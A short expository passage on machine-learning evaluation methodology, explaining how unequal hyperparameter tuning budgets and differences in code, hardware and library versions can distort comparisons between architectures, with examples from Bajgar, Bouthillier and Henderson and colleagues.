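Repeating a training also keeps the hyperparameters fixed, so an advantage from tuning can look like a better architecture. Bajgar and colleagues trained their reading-comprehension network with randomly chosen hyperparameters. The expected test accuracy was 61.3% for a single setting and 63.3% for the best of five, chosen on validation data. A team that tries five settings for its own network and one for the baseline can therefore expect to lead by two points even when the architectures are identical. Retraining both networks with new seeds would mostly reproduce the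 lead, because most of it comes from the settings. Giving both networks the same number of trials removes this advantage, and repeating the whole search shows how much the results still vary by chance.

Runs with different seeds also share one version of the code and usually one type of machine. Bouthillier and colleagues got different results from different graphics processors and versions of PyTorch, so they used one version and specific machines. This made their measurements cleaner but left this source of variation out of their estimates. Differences in code can matter a great deal, as Henderson and colleagues found when they compared two implementations of TRPO.
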